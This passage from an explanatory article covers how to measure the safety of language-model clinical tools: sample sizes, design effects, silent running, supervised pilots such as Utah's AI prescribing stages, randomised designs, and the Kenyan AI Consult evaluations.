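Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between sources rather than within them. The ICC is 0 if cases from the same source are no more alike than cases from different sources, and 1 if all cases from the same source give the same result. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same precision.

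Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on a model answering school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the 100 test problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to only about 13 independent ones. The actual loss of precision was somewhat larger because of how the test drew its templates. The experiment with safety reminders in the previous section had 501 cases built from 50 templates. With the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 65 independent cases, though clinical cases may vary more within a template than arithmetic problems do.

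A proof of concept published in September 2026 illustrates both small numbers and repeated cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, are a different team from the one that tested the prescription checker. They took 54 difficult emergency cases from a Chinese hospital and put each one to six models three times. Two emergency physicians scored the 972 answers without knowing which model had written them. The cases included 22 rare diseases, 24 patients whose first findings were misleading and 11 complications of treatment, with three cases in more than one category. These are the failure rates for four of the models, with 95% Wilson intervals:

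| Type of case | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare diseases (22 cases) | 6.1% (2.4–14.6) | 9.1% (4.2–18.4) | 28.8% (19.3–40.6) | 37.9% (27.1–49.9) |
| Misleading findings (24 cases) | 9.7% (4.8–18.7) | 6.9% (3.0–15.2) | 26.4% (17.6–37.6) | 22.2% (14.2–33.1) |
| Treatment complications (11 cases) | 6.1% (1.7–19.6) | 6.1% (1.7–19.6) | 18.2% (8.6–34.4) | 33.3% (19.8–50.4) |

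GPT-5.1 failed three times as often as Gemini 3 Pro on treatment complications, but the two intervals overlap widely. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat three answers to each of 11 cases as 33 separate cases. About a quarter of the variation in the models' overall scores came from differences between cases, and the rest from differences between runs. If failures followed the same pattern, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.25, or 1.5. The 33 answers would then give only as much information as 22 independent ones, and the last interval in the table would widen to about 17–54%. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* avoided this problem by calculating its intervals from whole cases instead of individual answers.

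Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of the framework study's limits. They call the results by category hypothesis-generating, and note that all the cases came from one hospital, the two physicians agreed only moderately, and no human clinicians attempted the cases. Each model gave dangerous advice in only 2 to 12 of its 162 answers, so they warn against ranking the three worst models. They are more confident in the difference between the two safest models, which gave dangerous advice in 1.5% of answers, and the other four, which did so in 6.0%. However, choosing the safest models by their results tends to exaggerate this difference.

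The study is stronger as evidence that a particular failure can happen. One patient seemed to be having a stroke but had a tear in his aorta, so drugs that prevent clotting could have killed him. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two safest models overall, reasoned correctly in two of their three attempts and recommended such drugs in the other. That is enough for a hospital to take the failure seriously, but it would need a larger sample to learn how often the failure would happen among its own patients.

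### Why early results tend to be too large

Suppose a tool lowers the error rate from 12% to 10%, and many teams each compare 100 records with the tool and 100 without. The teams' estimates will be about right on average. But only about 7% of the teams will get a statistically significant result, meaning one whose 95% interval excludes zero, and roughly one in nine of those results will show more errors with the tool. To show a significant reduction, a team that found 12 errors without the tool would have to find four or fewer with it, a drop of at least eight percentage points, when the true effect is two.

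If journals and press offices report only significant results, the effects readers see will be exaggerated. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the exaggeration is greater in studies with lower power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real effect. They single out pilot studies, which often have extremely low power.

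Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 randomised trials and estimated that the median trial had only 13% power to detect the treatment's true effect. A significant result from a trial with that power overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Nobody has made the same estimate for language-model tools, but a small study that reports a large, barely significant fall in errors deserves the same suspicion.

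Measuring many outcomes gives chance more opportunities. If a tool has no effect and a study tests k unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a model has no effect on errors, a study that tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level still has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference. With 20 outcomes, the chance is 64%. Error studies can easily test this many outcomes, because researchers can split errors by type, severity, clinic and month. The risk is lower when outcomes are related, but readers can't judge it unless the researchers report everything they tested.

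Checking the data repeatedly has a similar effect, and it is especially tempting with software that logs every visit. A team might test for a difference each week and stop when one appears. In a survey cited in *Big little lies*, 15.6% of researchers admitted to stopping this way. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* puts the risk of a false positive at 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 25% for 20. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting trials, gives a higher risk for five tests, about 19%. It allows repeated tests because a trial may need to stop early if a treatment is harmful, but it calls for researchers to plan them in advance and adjust the statistics.

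Developers can keep rewriting a language model's prompt, which adds a source of exaggeration that drug trials don't have. If a developer tests ten prompts that are all 90% accurate on the same 50 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 96% on average. The developer would seem to have cut errors from 10% to 4%, even though the prompts are equally good. Real prompts tend to fail on the same hard cases, which reduces the inflation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, treat this as another form of the winner's curse and show that it can change which system looks best.

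Mitra and Mahmud measured how much of the improvement from revising a prompt is lost on new cases. Across 17 revised prompts, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used to choose between versions, but by 5.2 points on cases kept aside. In a separate check, accuracy was 95.3% when the program that rewrites the prompt could learn from the test cases, and 73.4% when it could not. A small tuning set can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by about eight points on 120 new ones.

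### How many patients a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, researchers choose the smallest fall in errors they want to be able to detect. For two equal groups of independent patients, the number needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%:

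n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

To detect a fall from 2% to 1.7%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) / 0.003² ≈ 31,700

The second comparison needs nearly 14 times as many patients, mostly because the formula squares the difference. Halving a 2% error rate is a large effect, but a study with 2,300 patients per group would record, on average, only about 46 errors in one group and 23 in the other.

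Trials of these tools usually need more, because they often assign the tool to clinicians or clinics instead of individual patients. One careful clinician makes few errors with any patient, so that clinician's patients are not independent. The design effect applies here too, with m as the number of patients per clinician. With 50 patients each and an intracluster correlation of 0.02 (a figure chosen for illustration), it is 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98, which nearly doubles both samples:

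| Fall to detect | Independent patients per group | Patients per group, 50 per clinician | Clinicians per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 4,600 | 92 |
| 2% to 1.7% | 31,700 | 62,700 | 1,250 |

Following the same few clinicians for longer soon stops helping. If outcomes among one clinician's patients have a correlation of 0.02, even thousands of those patients provide no more information than 50 independent patients would. A trial in four clinics may therefore have a small effective sample size even if it records an enormous number of visits.

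Imperfect reviewers increase the required sample size much further. The reviewers in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 85%, would measure a true fall from 2% to 1% as a fall from 16.1% to 15.6%. Detecting that would take about 69,000 independent patients per group instead of 2,300. For rare errors, spending money on a better reference standard may help more than spending it on recruiting patients.

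### Planning a trial from a pilot

Putting a pilot's result into the sample-size formula can make the next trial too small. A team that saw errors fall from 12 to 8 in its 100 records would calculate that it needs about 880 patients per group. If the true fall is from 12% to 10%, it needs about 3,800. With 880, the trial would have about 27% power, so its result would probably not be significant, and people might conclude that a useful tool doesn't work. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes the same sequence for a drug that seems to lower risk by 35% in an early study but really lowers it by 8%.

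Chance can distort the result of any one pilot, and selection across pilots adds a bias. Sim (2019) points out in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* that teams are more likely to go on to a full trial when the pilot looks good, so the pilots that lead to full trials are disproportionately the ones that overestimated the effect.

A pilot's effect is also an unreliable basis for deciding whether to run the trial at all. Sim cites simulations in which researchers went ahead only if the pilot's effect reached the smallest size that would matter. They went ahead 19% of the time when the treatment did nothing, and gave up 19% of the time when its true effect was twice that size.

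Sim argues that the sample size formula should use the smallest difference that clinicians and patients judge worth finding, whatever the pilot showed. If a clinic decides that a checker is worth its cost only if it prevents at least one error per 100 visits, the trial should be large enough to detect a reduction of that size.

A pilot can supply other figures the plan needs, such as the error rate without the tool, how often reviewers agree and how many clinicians open the tool. These are uncertain too, but researchers can often revise them as a trial's data come in. But Qiu cites simulations showing that pilots are usually too small to estimate the intracluster correlation precisely enough, so a team may do better to borrow a range of values from larger studies in similar clinics and plan for the high end.

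## Testing in live care

Before committing to a large trial, a team needs to know that its tool works on live records and that clinicians can use it safely. Most teams therefore introduce it gradually. They run it with its output hidden, then show the output to a few clinicians under supervision, and finally compare care with and without the tool, which is the only step that can show a reduction in errors.

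### Silent running

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the tool runs on patients' records during live care, but clinicians never see its output. It reads each record at the moment it would normally give advice and saves the advice with a timestamp. Reviewers later compare the advice with what the clinician did.

Researchers choose and prepare stored cases, but live records come with errors and delays. Laboratory results can arrive late, staff can type a weight into the wrong box, and the internet connection can drop. Whether a reading is abnormal can also depend on local conditions. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes AI Consult flagging an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where that reading is unremarkable because the altitude is about 1,800 metres.

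Suppose a group of clinics with 20 clinicians and 400 visits a day runs a checker silently, and it raises an alert in 15% of visits. That is three alerts per clinician per day, which they could probably read. Reviewers check a random sample of 200 alerts and find that 90 are right, a precision of 45% (95% confidence interval 38–52%). They also have to review visits with no alert. If six of 300 such visits contain an error, then:

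correct alerts = 0.15 × 0.45 = 6.75% of visits

missed errors = 0.85 × 0.02 = 1.7% of visits

sensitivity = 6.75 / (6.75 + 1.7) ≈ 80%

The sensitivity is a rough estimate because six errors in 300 visits are compatible with a true rate from 0.9% to 4.3%. The sensitivity could therefore be as low as 65% or as high as 90%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the precision.

An alert also has to arrive before the clinician makes the decision. If a model has 80% sensitivity but a third of its correct alerts appear after the clinician has signed the prescription, it flags only 53% of errors in time. An average delay can hide this, so a study should report the share of alerts that arrived in time.

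Silent running can also measure how many errors the staff would have caught anyway. If the checker flags a wrong dose at 10:00 and a pharmacist corrects it at 10:20, the alert was right but would have prevented very little. The number of correct, timely alerts about errors that nobody else fixed is an upper limit on how many errors the alerts could remove.

The team needs a plan for hidden alerts about immediate danger. A reviewer who sees that a patient is about to take a lethal dose should phone the clinic, even though the call changes the care the study is measuring. The team can record and report these calls.

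Tools that write text can go through a similar test. The Dutch hospital in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of doctor-written and model-written summaries before the software went into routine use. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The overall quality scores were very close and did not show this gap.

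Silent running can't measure anything that depends on how clinicians react. In the earlier formula for net error reduction, it can supply the starting error rate (e), the share of errors the tool correctly flags (s) and the rate of harmful advice (h), but not the shares of good advice (a) and bad advice (b) that clinicians follow. It also can't show whether clinicians become less careful once they know software is checking their work.

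### Supervised early use

To learn how clinicians react, the team shows the output to a small group and watches closely. The software logs whether it displayed each piece of advice, whether the clinician opened it, whether they accepted, changed or rejected it, and what they finally did. Reviewers then judge a sample of the advice:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
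| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Error removed | Error remains |
| Advice is wrong | Error introduced | No new error, but some lost time |

An acceptance rate means little without judgements of which flags were right. Suppose 70 of 100 flags are right and clinicians accept 80. Suppose also that each accepted right flag removes one error and each accepted wrong flag creates one. If clinicians accept 65 right flags and 15 wrong ones, errors fall by 50. If they accept 50 right flags and all 30 wrong ones, errors fall by only 20.

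Clinicians may also stop looking at a tool's output. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial by Chin and colleagues of a chart summariser built into Epic, a widely used electronic patient record system. Clinicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software produced in 90 days. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third, so a two-week pilot would have overstated how much clinicians used the tool.

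The same trial gives a good reason to measure time from logs. Clinicians using the summariser reported a workload 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, but the summariser saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. Clinicians who find a task less tiring may believe it has also become quicker.

Studies should log near misses separately from patient outcomes. When a pharmacist stops a bad recommendation, it doesn't show up in the patient's outcome, but a pharmacist might miss the same one on a busier day.

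Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*. Their tool, AIFYA, runs on a tablet and combines a version of GPT-4 with Kenya's national protocols for newborn care. Staff at public hospitals in Bungoma County used it from September 2024 to June 2025. They had to acknowledge, modify or reject every recommendation before continuing, and the software logged each choice.

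Two neonatologists reviewed 118 of the recommendations, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 88 correct, 18 partially correct (safe but incomplete or not the best option) and 12 incorrect (potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines). Most of the problems in complicated dosing cases concerned adjustments for the weight of extremely premature babies. AIFYA links each recommendation to a page of the protocols so that staff can check it, and the reviewers found that 113 of the 118 links supported the advice. Since 12 recommendations were incorrect and only five links failed to support the advice, at least seven incorrect recommendations had a supporting link, which might have reassured a nurse who followed it.

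The 10% error rate applies only to the software's advice. Kuria and colleagues don't report how often staff followed the incorrect recommendations, although the software logged overrides, so the study gives no rate of errors introduced into care. That rate would be the most useful number for planning a trial, and it is missing even though the study followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI. The error rate may also differ in everyday use, because the researchers selected cases with complete information to cover common conditions and different levels of difficulty. The paper also reports its size inconsistently, giving the number of newborns as 532 or 550 and the number of facilities as two, three or four.

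Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 study at Mount Sinai in New York. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated 706 summaries that an Epic record assistant wrote during 445 patient encounters in seven hospitals. On average, the tool used 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. When the researchers had it summarise the same record again, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

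Checking 706 summaries by hand would have taken too long, so the team built a detector that split each summary into small factual statements and looked for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven per summary. But the team had validated the detector on only five summaries, containing 295 statements, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% and disagreed on about nine. If 12% of those statements were hallucinations, there were only about 35 to find, so nine mistakes are a lot, and a detector that approved every statement would have agreed with physicians on about 88%. The true rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower than 11.79%, and that figure doesn't separate trivial errors from dangerous ones.

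Bodanki and colleagues also surveyed clinicians, of whom 97.8% found the tool easy to use but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little checking. That caution is encouraging if clinicians act on it. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to trace the tool's false statements into later notes and orders, and count how many changed a patient's care.

### When to stop

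Before the first patient is seen, a team should decide what would make it pause the test, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. One sensible rule is to pause at once if a clinician follows wrong advice from the model and a patient suffers serious harm. Another is to pause if the model introduces more than a set number of errors in the first few hundred visits. Someone who doesn't work for the developer should have the power to enforce these rules.

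Developers can remove one function of a tool instead of stopping the whole tool. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, developers in Taiwan found during early testing that their model sometimes invented figures, such as an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. They tightened the instructions and had nurses check every note, but still judged the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, which the software now copies directly from the record, and kept it for summarising examination reports.

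Utah has built supervision into several pilots of AI prescribing. The best known, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October, lets software from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

| Stage | Who issues the prescription | Physician's review |
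| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | AI, after a physician approves | Every prescription, in advance |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | AI alone | Daily, afterwards |
| Remainder of the year | AI alone | Weekly, on a sample |

The system can only choose from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne, so most mistakes should be mild, which makes it a reasonable place to start. But the stages are small for detecting rare problems. By the rule of three, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without a serious error, and 0.6% after 500.

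According to the company, clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure doesn't show whether the system reduces errors, because it includes no comparison with the errors dermatologists or family doctors make, or with patients who get no treatment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the arrangement relaxes certain rules and is not an endorsement of the system.

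In another Utah pilot, the state's Department of Commerce requires a system from a company called Legion to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions and more than 99% on the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If the system's true agreement rate were 97%, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage but almost no chance of passing the second. If the true rate were 99%, it would still fail the first stage about 11% of the time. The larger second stage makes the scheme fairly strict, although patients receive those 1,000 prescriptions before a physician reviews them.

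Agreement rates treat all disagreements alike, whether they concern a preference between two creams or a dangerous drug interaction. A third pilot, of Doctronic's prescription renewal software, addresses this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that reviewers score the risk of each disagreement, and that the system must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

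All these checks become weaker if physicians see the AI's choice before making their own. A reviewer with 40 cases to get through may approve a choice they would not have made themselves. For a random subset of patients, a physician could choose a treatment from the same information without seeing the AI's answer. Comparing the rate of agreement in that subset with the rate in the other cases would show how much of the agreement comes from reviewers going along with the AI.

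### When the advice is wrong

Supervision protects patients only if clinicians notice bad advice. The cleanest way to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, is to randomise clinicians, or the cases they see, to correct advice, deliberately wrong advice or none. Researchers have to do this with invented patients, since they can't give false advice about real ones.

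In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, false warnings led many medical students to leave out a safe drug. But the students were using older, rule-based alerts, which didn't give the kind of reasons a language model writes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fluent explanation would make a wrong recommendation more persuasive or make its flaws easier for a physician to spot.

Evidence from patient care is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a tool at NYU Langone Health that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts, but senior doctors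 then found more inaccuracies in the AI's.

Automation bias would produce this pattern, but so would AI drafts that started with more factual mistakes and fewer clumsy sentences. Equally careful residents would then have made fewer style edits and still left more mistakes behind. Reviewers could tell the two explanations apart by marking the errors in each draft before a resident sees it, then counting how many the resident fixes.

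Automation bias also undermines studies that ask users to judge safety. epocrates describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford by Grolleau and colleagues in which software emailed draft summaries overnight to 11 hospital doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers concluded from safety outcomes the doctors reported that such software can be used with minimal risk. A doctor who trusts a plausible false statement won't report it, so the study needed a second person to check at least some of the final summaries against the records.

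### Why before-and-after studies mislead

Once a tool seems safe, counting errors before and after its introduction is hard to interpret, because other changes usually come with it. In Bungoma, the odds that staff followed the newborn-care protocols rose by 5% a month while they used AIFYA (95% confidence interval 2–8%). Over the nine months between the first month and the last, that compounds to a 55% increase in the odds. If staff had followed the protocols 60% of the time at the start, that would have risen to about 70% by the end.

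Factors other than the tool could explain the improvement. Everyone who used it had also taken a two-day course that included a refresher on the same protocols, and had to score at least 80% on a test. Experienced colleagues then coached them on the wards. Staff also knew that researchers were studying their work, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect). Adherence might also have been rising already. Kuria and colleagues mention most of these explanations and decline to attribute the improvement to AIFYA.

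Clinics also tend to look for a solution after an unusually bad period. If errors jumped from 10% to 14% last month by chance, they will probably fall back towards 10% next month whether or not the clinic buys anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Seasons cause a similar problem, because a clinic that is full of malaria cases in May and sore throats in August will make different mistakes in each month.

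Some designs can reduce these problems without randomisation. A clinic can plot its error rate for a year or more before and after the change, to see whether the rate was already falling. It can also compare its results with those of similar clinics that don't get the tool. Suppose errors fall from 12% to 8% in clinics with the tool, and from 12% to 9.5% in clinics without it. The best estimate of the effect is 1.5 percentage points instead of 4. That assumes the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, which nobody can check directly.

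### What to randomise

Randomisation makes that assumption much safer, since only chance decides who gets the tool. Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics.

Randomising individual patients requires the smallest sample. The software might show its advice for a random half of visits and hide it for the rest. But the same clinician then treats both groups. If the tool teaches a clinician to check kidney function before prescribing a certain drug, the clinician will do it for every patient. This contamination makes the groups more alike. Suppose the tool lowers errors from 12% to 8%, but half of that benefit carries over to the comparison group. The comparison group's rate then falls to 10%, so the measured difference is 2 points instead of 4, and the study needs roughly four times as many patients to detect it.

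Randomising clinicians keeps each person's habits in one group. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) divided 238 physicians from 14 specialties into three equal groups, two of which each used a different AI scribe. With only about 80 physicians per group, chance could easily have put more of the exhausted physicians in one group. The researchers therefore restricted the random draw to allocations that balanced burnout, time spent on notes and clinic days per week. A trial of error reduction could balance clinicians' earlier error rates in the same way. Colleagues in the same building still share advice, so some contamination between groups remains.

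Randomising whole clinics limits contamination further, unless staff move between them. However, it increases the design effect, and there are often too few clinics for randomisation to balance the differences between them. With three clinics in each arm, one excellent manager could account for the entire difference in results.

Managers who have already bought a tool may refuse to withhold it from anyone. They can still introduce it in random order, as the Australian children's hospital did with electronic prescribing. In this staggered rollout, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic begins without the tool and ends with it:

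| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinic A | Without | With | With | With |
| Clinic B | Without | Without | With | With |
| Clinic C | Without | Without | Without | With |

Most of the months with the tool come late in the study. If the error rate were falling by one percentage point a month at every clinic for unrelated reasons, and the tool did nothing, comparing all the months with the tool to all the months without it would make the tool appear to cut errors by about 1.7 points. The analysis therefore has to adjust for calendar month, so it relies heavily on months 2 and 3, when some clinics have the tool and others don't.

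The best time to randomise is just before a planned launch, when not everyone can have the tool at once anyway. Chin and colleagues tested their summariser this way. UCLA's registration for the trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes assigning 284 physicians to the tool or usual care for 90 days before the health system released it to everyone.

### Keeping the comparison fair

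Clinicians always know whether they have the tool, but the reviewers who judge errors don't need to know. "Blinded" can mean several things, so a paper should specify what its reviewers didn't know. Kuria and colleagues describe their review as blinded in the abstract. In the methods section, they explain that the reviewers couldn't see each other's ratings but knew the recommendations came from an AI. The reviewers therefore rated independently of each other, but their opinions of AI could still have affected their ratings.

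Researchers should analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including clinicians who never opened the tool. Comparing users with non-users can show a benefit that doesn't exist, even though it seems fairer to the tool. Suppose the tool has no effect and each group has 1,000 visits, half handled by careful clinicians who make errors in 8% of visits and half by hurried ones who make errors in 16%. If only the careful clinicians open the tool, the error rate in the tool group will be 8% for users and 16% for non-users, although the overall rate is 12% in both groups.

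| Comparison | With the tool | Without the tool | Apparent reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By assigned group | 12% | 12% | None |
| By whether clinicians opened it | 8% | 13.3% | 40% |

The 40% comes entirely from which clinicians chose to use the tool. If few clinicians use a good tool, an analysis by assigned group will show a small effect, but a clinic that installed the tool under the same conditions would get that same effect. Researchers can report usage alongside the result.

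Running the tool silently in the comparison group, as Korom and colleagues did with AI Consult, is also the most direct way to measure how many errors the tool introduces in real care. It accounts for mistakes that clinicians would have made without the tool's advice. Suppose reviewers find 200 visits in each group where the tool gave harmful advice, and clinicians made the recommended mistake in 30 visits when they saw the advice and in 10 when they didn't. The tool then introduced about 20 errors, not 30.

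Unlike a drug, a model can change partway through a trial. If the developer replaces it in month 3, the result averages the effects of two versions, and a clinic can install only one of them. In a staggered rollout, the clinics that start last may use only the newer version, so their results mix the effect of the update with the effect of having less practice with the tool. As in tests on stored cases, researchers should keep the model, the prompt and any documents the model searches unchanged. If a safety problem forces a change, they should record the date, report results for each version and run both versions several times on the same saved inputs to see how much the advice differs.

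### After launch

A trial's result can go out of date when the model, the staff or the patients change, so hospitals need to keep measuring. The software can track how often it raises alerts and how often clinicians open and override them. If the alert rate jumps from 15% to 25% overnight, the cause is more likely to be an update or a new form than a decline in the doctors' skill. Usage figures can't show whether care is still safer, so reviewers also need to judge a random sample of visits every month, including visits with no alert. A hospital could also keep a small random group of clinicians on the old system for a while.

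The sample has to be large enough to detect serious errors, even when they are rare. Suppose one in 500 of the Utah system's acne prescriptions contains a serious error and a physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week. The physician would come across a serious error about once every 25 weeks, or about twice during the year-long pilot.

Most hospitals rely more on staff to report problems. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can collect cases from many hospitals and reveal failures too rare for any one hospital to see twice. A single well-described report may be enough to justify a warning.

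Voluntary reports can't provide an error rate, however, because nobody knows what share of errors they include:

reports = errors × share that staff notice × share of those that they report

A hospital that receives 40 error reports from 10,000 uses of a tool can't calculate the error rate without knowing what share of errors staff notice and report. If the share is half, there were 80 errors, a rate of 0.8%. If it is one in 20, there were 800, a rate of 8%. A network of many hospitals may also not know how many times clinicians used the tool.

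The share can also change over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about 3,000 a month. That was roughly six times the pilot's rate, but the volume of feedback fell. Yuksel attributes this to people reporting less once a tool becomes routine, and recommends adding automated monitoring. Automation bias could reduce reports further, since clinicians who trust a tool more will notice fewer of its mistakes.

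A hospital can estimate how many errors its staff fail to report by comparing their reports with the random sample. If reviewers find 25 errors in the sampled visits and staff had reported two of them, the reporting system catches roughly 8% of errors. That estimate is uncertain with so few errors, and it doesn't apply to another hospital or to the same hospital a year later.

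## One tool in Kenya measured four ways

Four of the several studies of AI Consult measured its safety or benefits, each in a different way. The safety results range from no harmful advice to harmful advice in one visit in 13. Estimates of its benefits range from 16% fewer diagnostic errors to no detectable change in patient outcomes.

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has studied for three years and spent a year as a supervised intern, rather than a doctor. Penda launched version 1 of AI Consult in February 2024, and clinicians had to click a button to ask it for advice. Version 2, which replaced it in January 2025, reads the notes automatically during every visit.

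| Evaluation | Version | What it measured | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penda's audit, 2024 | 1 | Quality of the advice in 99 cases | Nothing harmful |
| Expert review, July–September 2024 | 1 | Advice and notes from 1,469 visits | Harmful advice in 7.8% |
| Comparison of clinicians, January–April 2025 | 2 | Errors in the notes of 5,666 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
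| Randomised trial, April–July 2025 | 2 | Treatment failure in 9,347 patients | No significant difference |

### Two verdicts on version 1

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team picked 100 cases at random soon after the launch and scored each piece of advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 pieces a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too few notes to judge. None of the 99 scored pieces was rated harmful, but by the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still be up to 3%.

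The expert review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found a much higher rate. Thirty Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for full advice. They judged that the advice contained something harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5–9.3%). They rated the concern major in 37 of these visits and minor in 78.

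Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the audit's standard, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, and they may also have reviewed different advice.

The audit team gave each response a single score for usefulness and harm together, so a response with four good suggestions and one bad one could easily have earned a 4. The expert panel answered a separate question about harm, using a broad definition that included failing to mention an important possible diagnosis. When the researchers rechecked the cases with major concerns, they found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable test or drug that the clinician had already written down. If the audit team would have marked only the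 major concerns (2.5% of visits) as harmful, a sample of 99 with no harmful responses would be unlikely but not extraordinary, with a probability of about 8%.

Penda's staff were reviewing a tool that Penda had built, so they may have been more inclined than outsiders to see its advice as reasonable. The panel was more independent, although Penda recruited it and two of the four physicians who set its reference answers worked for Penda.

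How strict each reviewer was also affected the panel's result. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. No reviewer saw more than 120 cases, so this doctor found a major concern in at least 8% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 2% for the other reviewers. Only a tenth of the records had a second reviewer.

The model may also have changed. The panel reviewed advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released three months after Penda launched version 1, so an early audit could have covered an older model.

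The panel's figure is the more reliable of the two because the sample was larger and the doctors looked specifically for harm. But the true rate of advice that most doctors would consider dangerous is probably closer to 2.5% than to 7.8%.

### What clinicians did with the advice

In 62% of the visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to version 1. Of the 115 pieces of harmful advice, they seemed to follow 25 fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final notes. Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and found no patient harmed as a result.

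Clinicians' own first notes were riskier than the advice. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of them (37%), most often because of an unsuitable drug. The paper's abstract states that the risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 encounters, but the results section divides these into 67 in which the risk disappeared and 51 in which it only shrank. (It is a coincidence that 67 is also the number of harmful suggestions in the final notes.)

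The net benefit depends on how partial cases are counted. The tool reduced or removed 118 risks, and clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 harmful suggestions. If partial cases count the same as full ones, the net benefit is 51 cases, or 3.5 per 100 visits. If only complete removals count as benefits but any adoption counts as harm, there is no net benefit, because the tool completely removed 67 risks.

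Neither figure measures the net reduction in errors, because there was no comparison group. Some clinicians would have corrected their notes without the tool. Where the tool's output agreed with a mistake the clinician had already made, the tool missed an error but did not introduce one.

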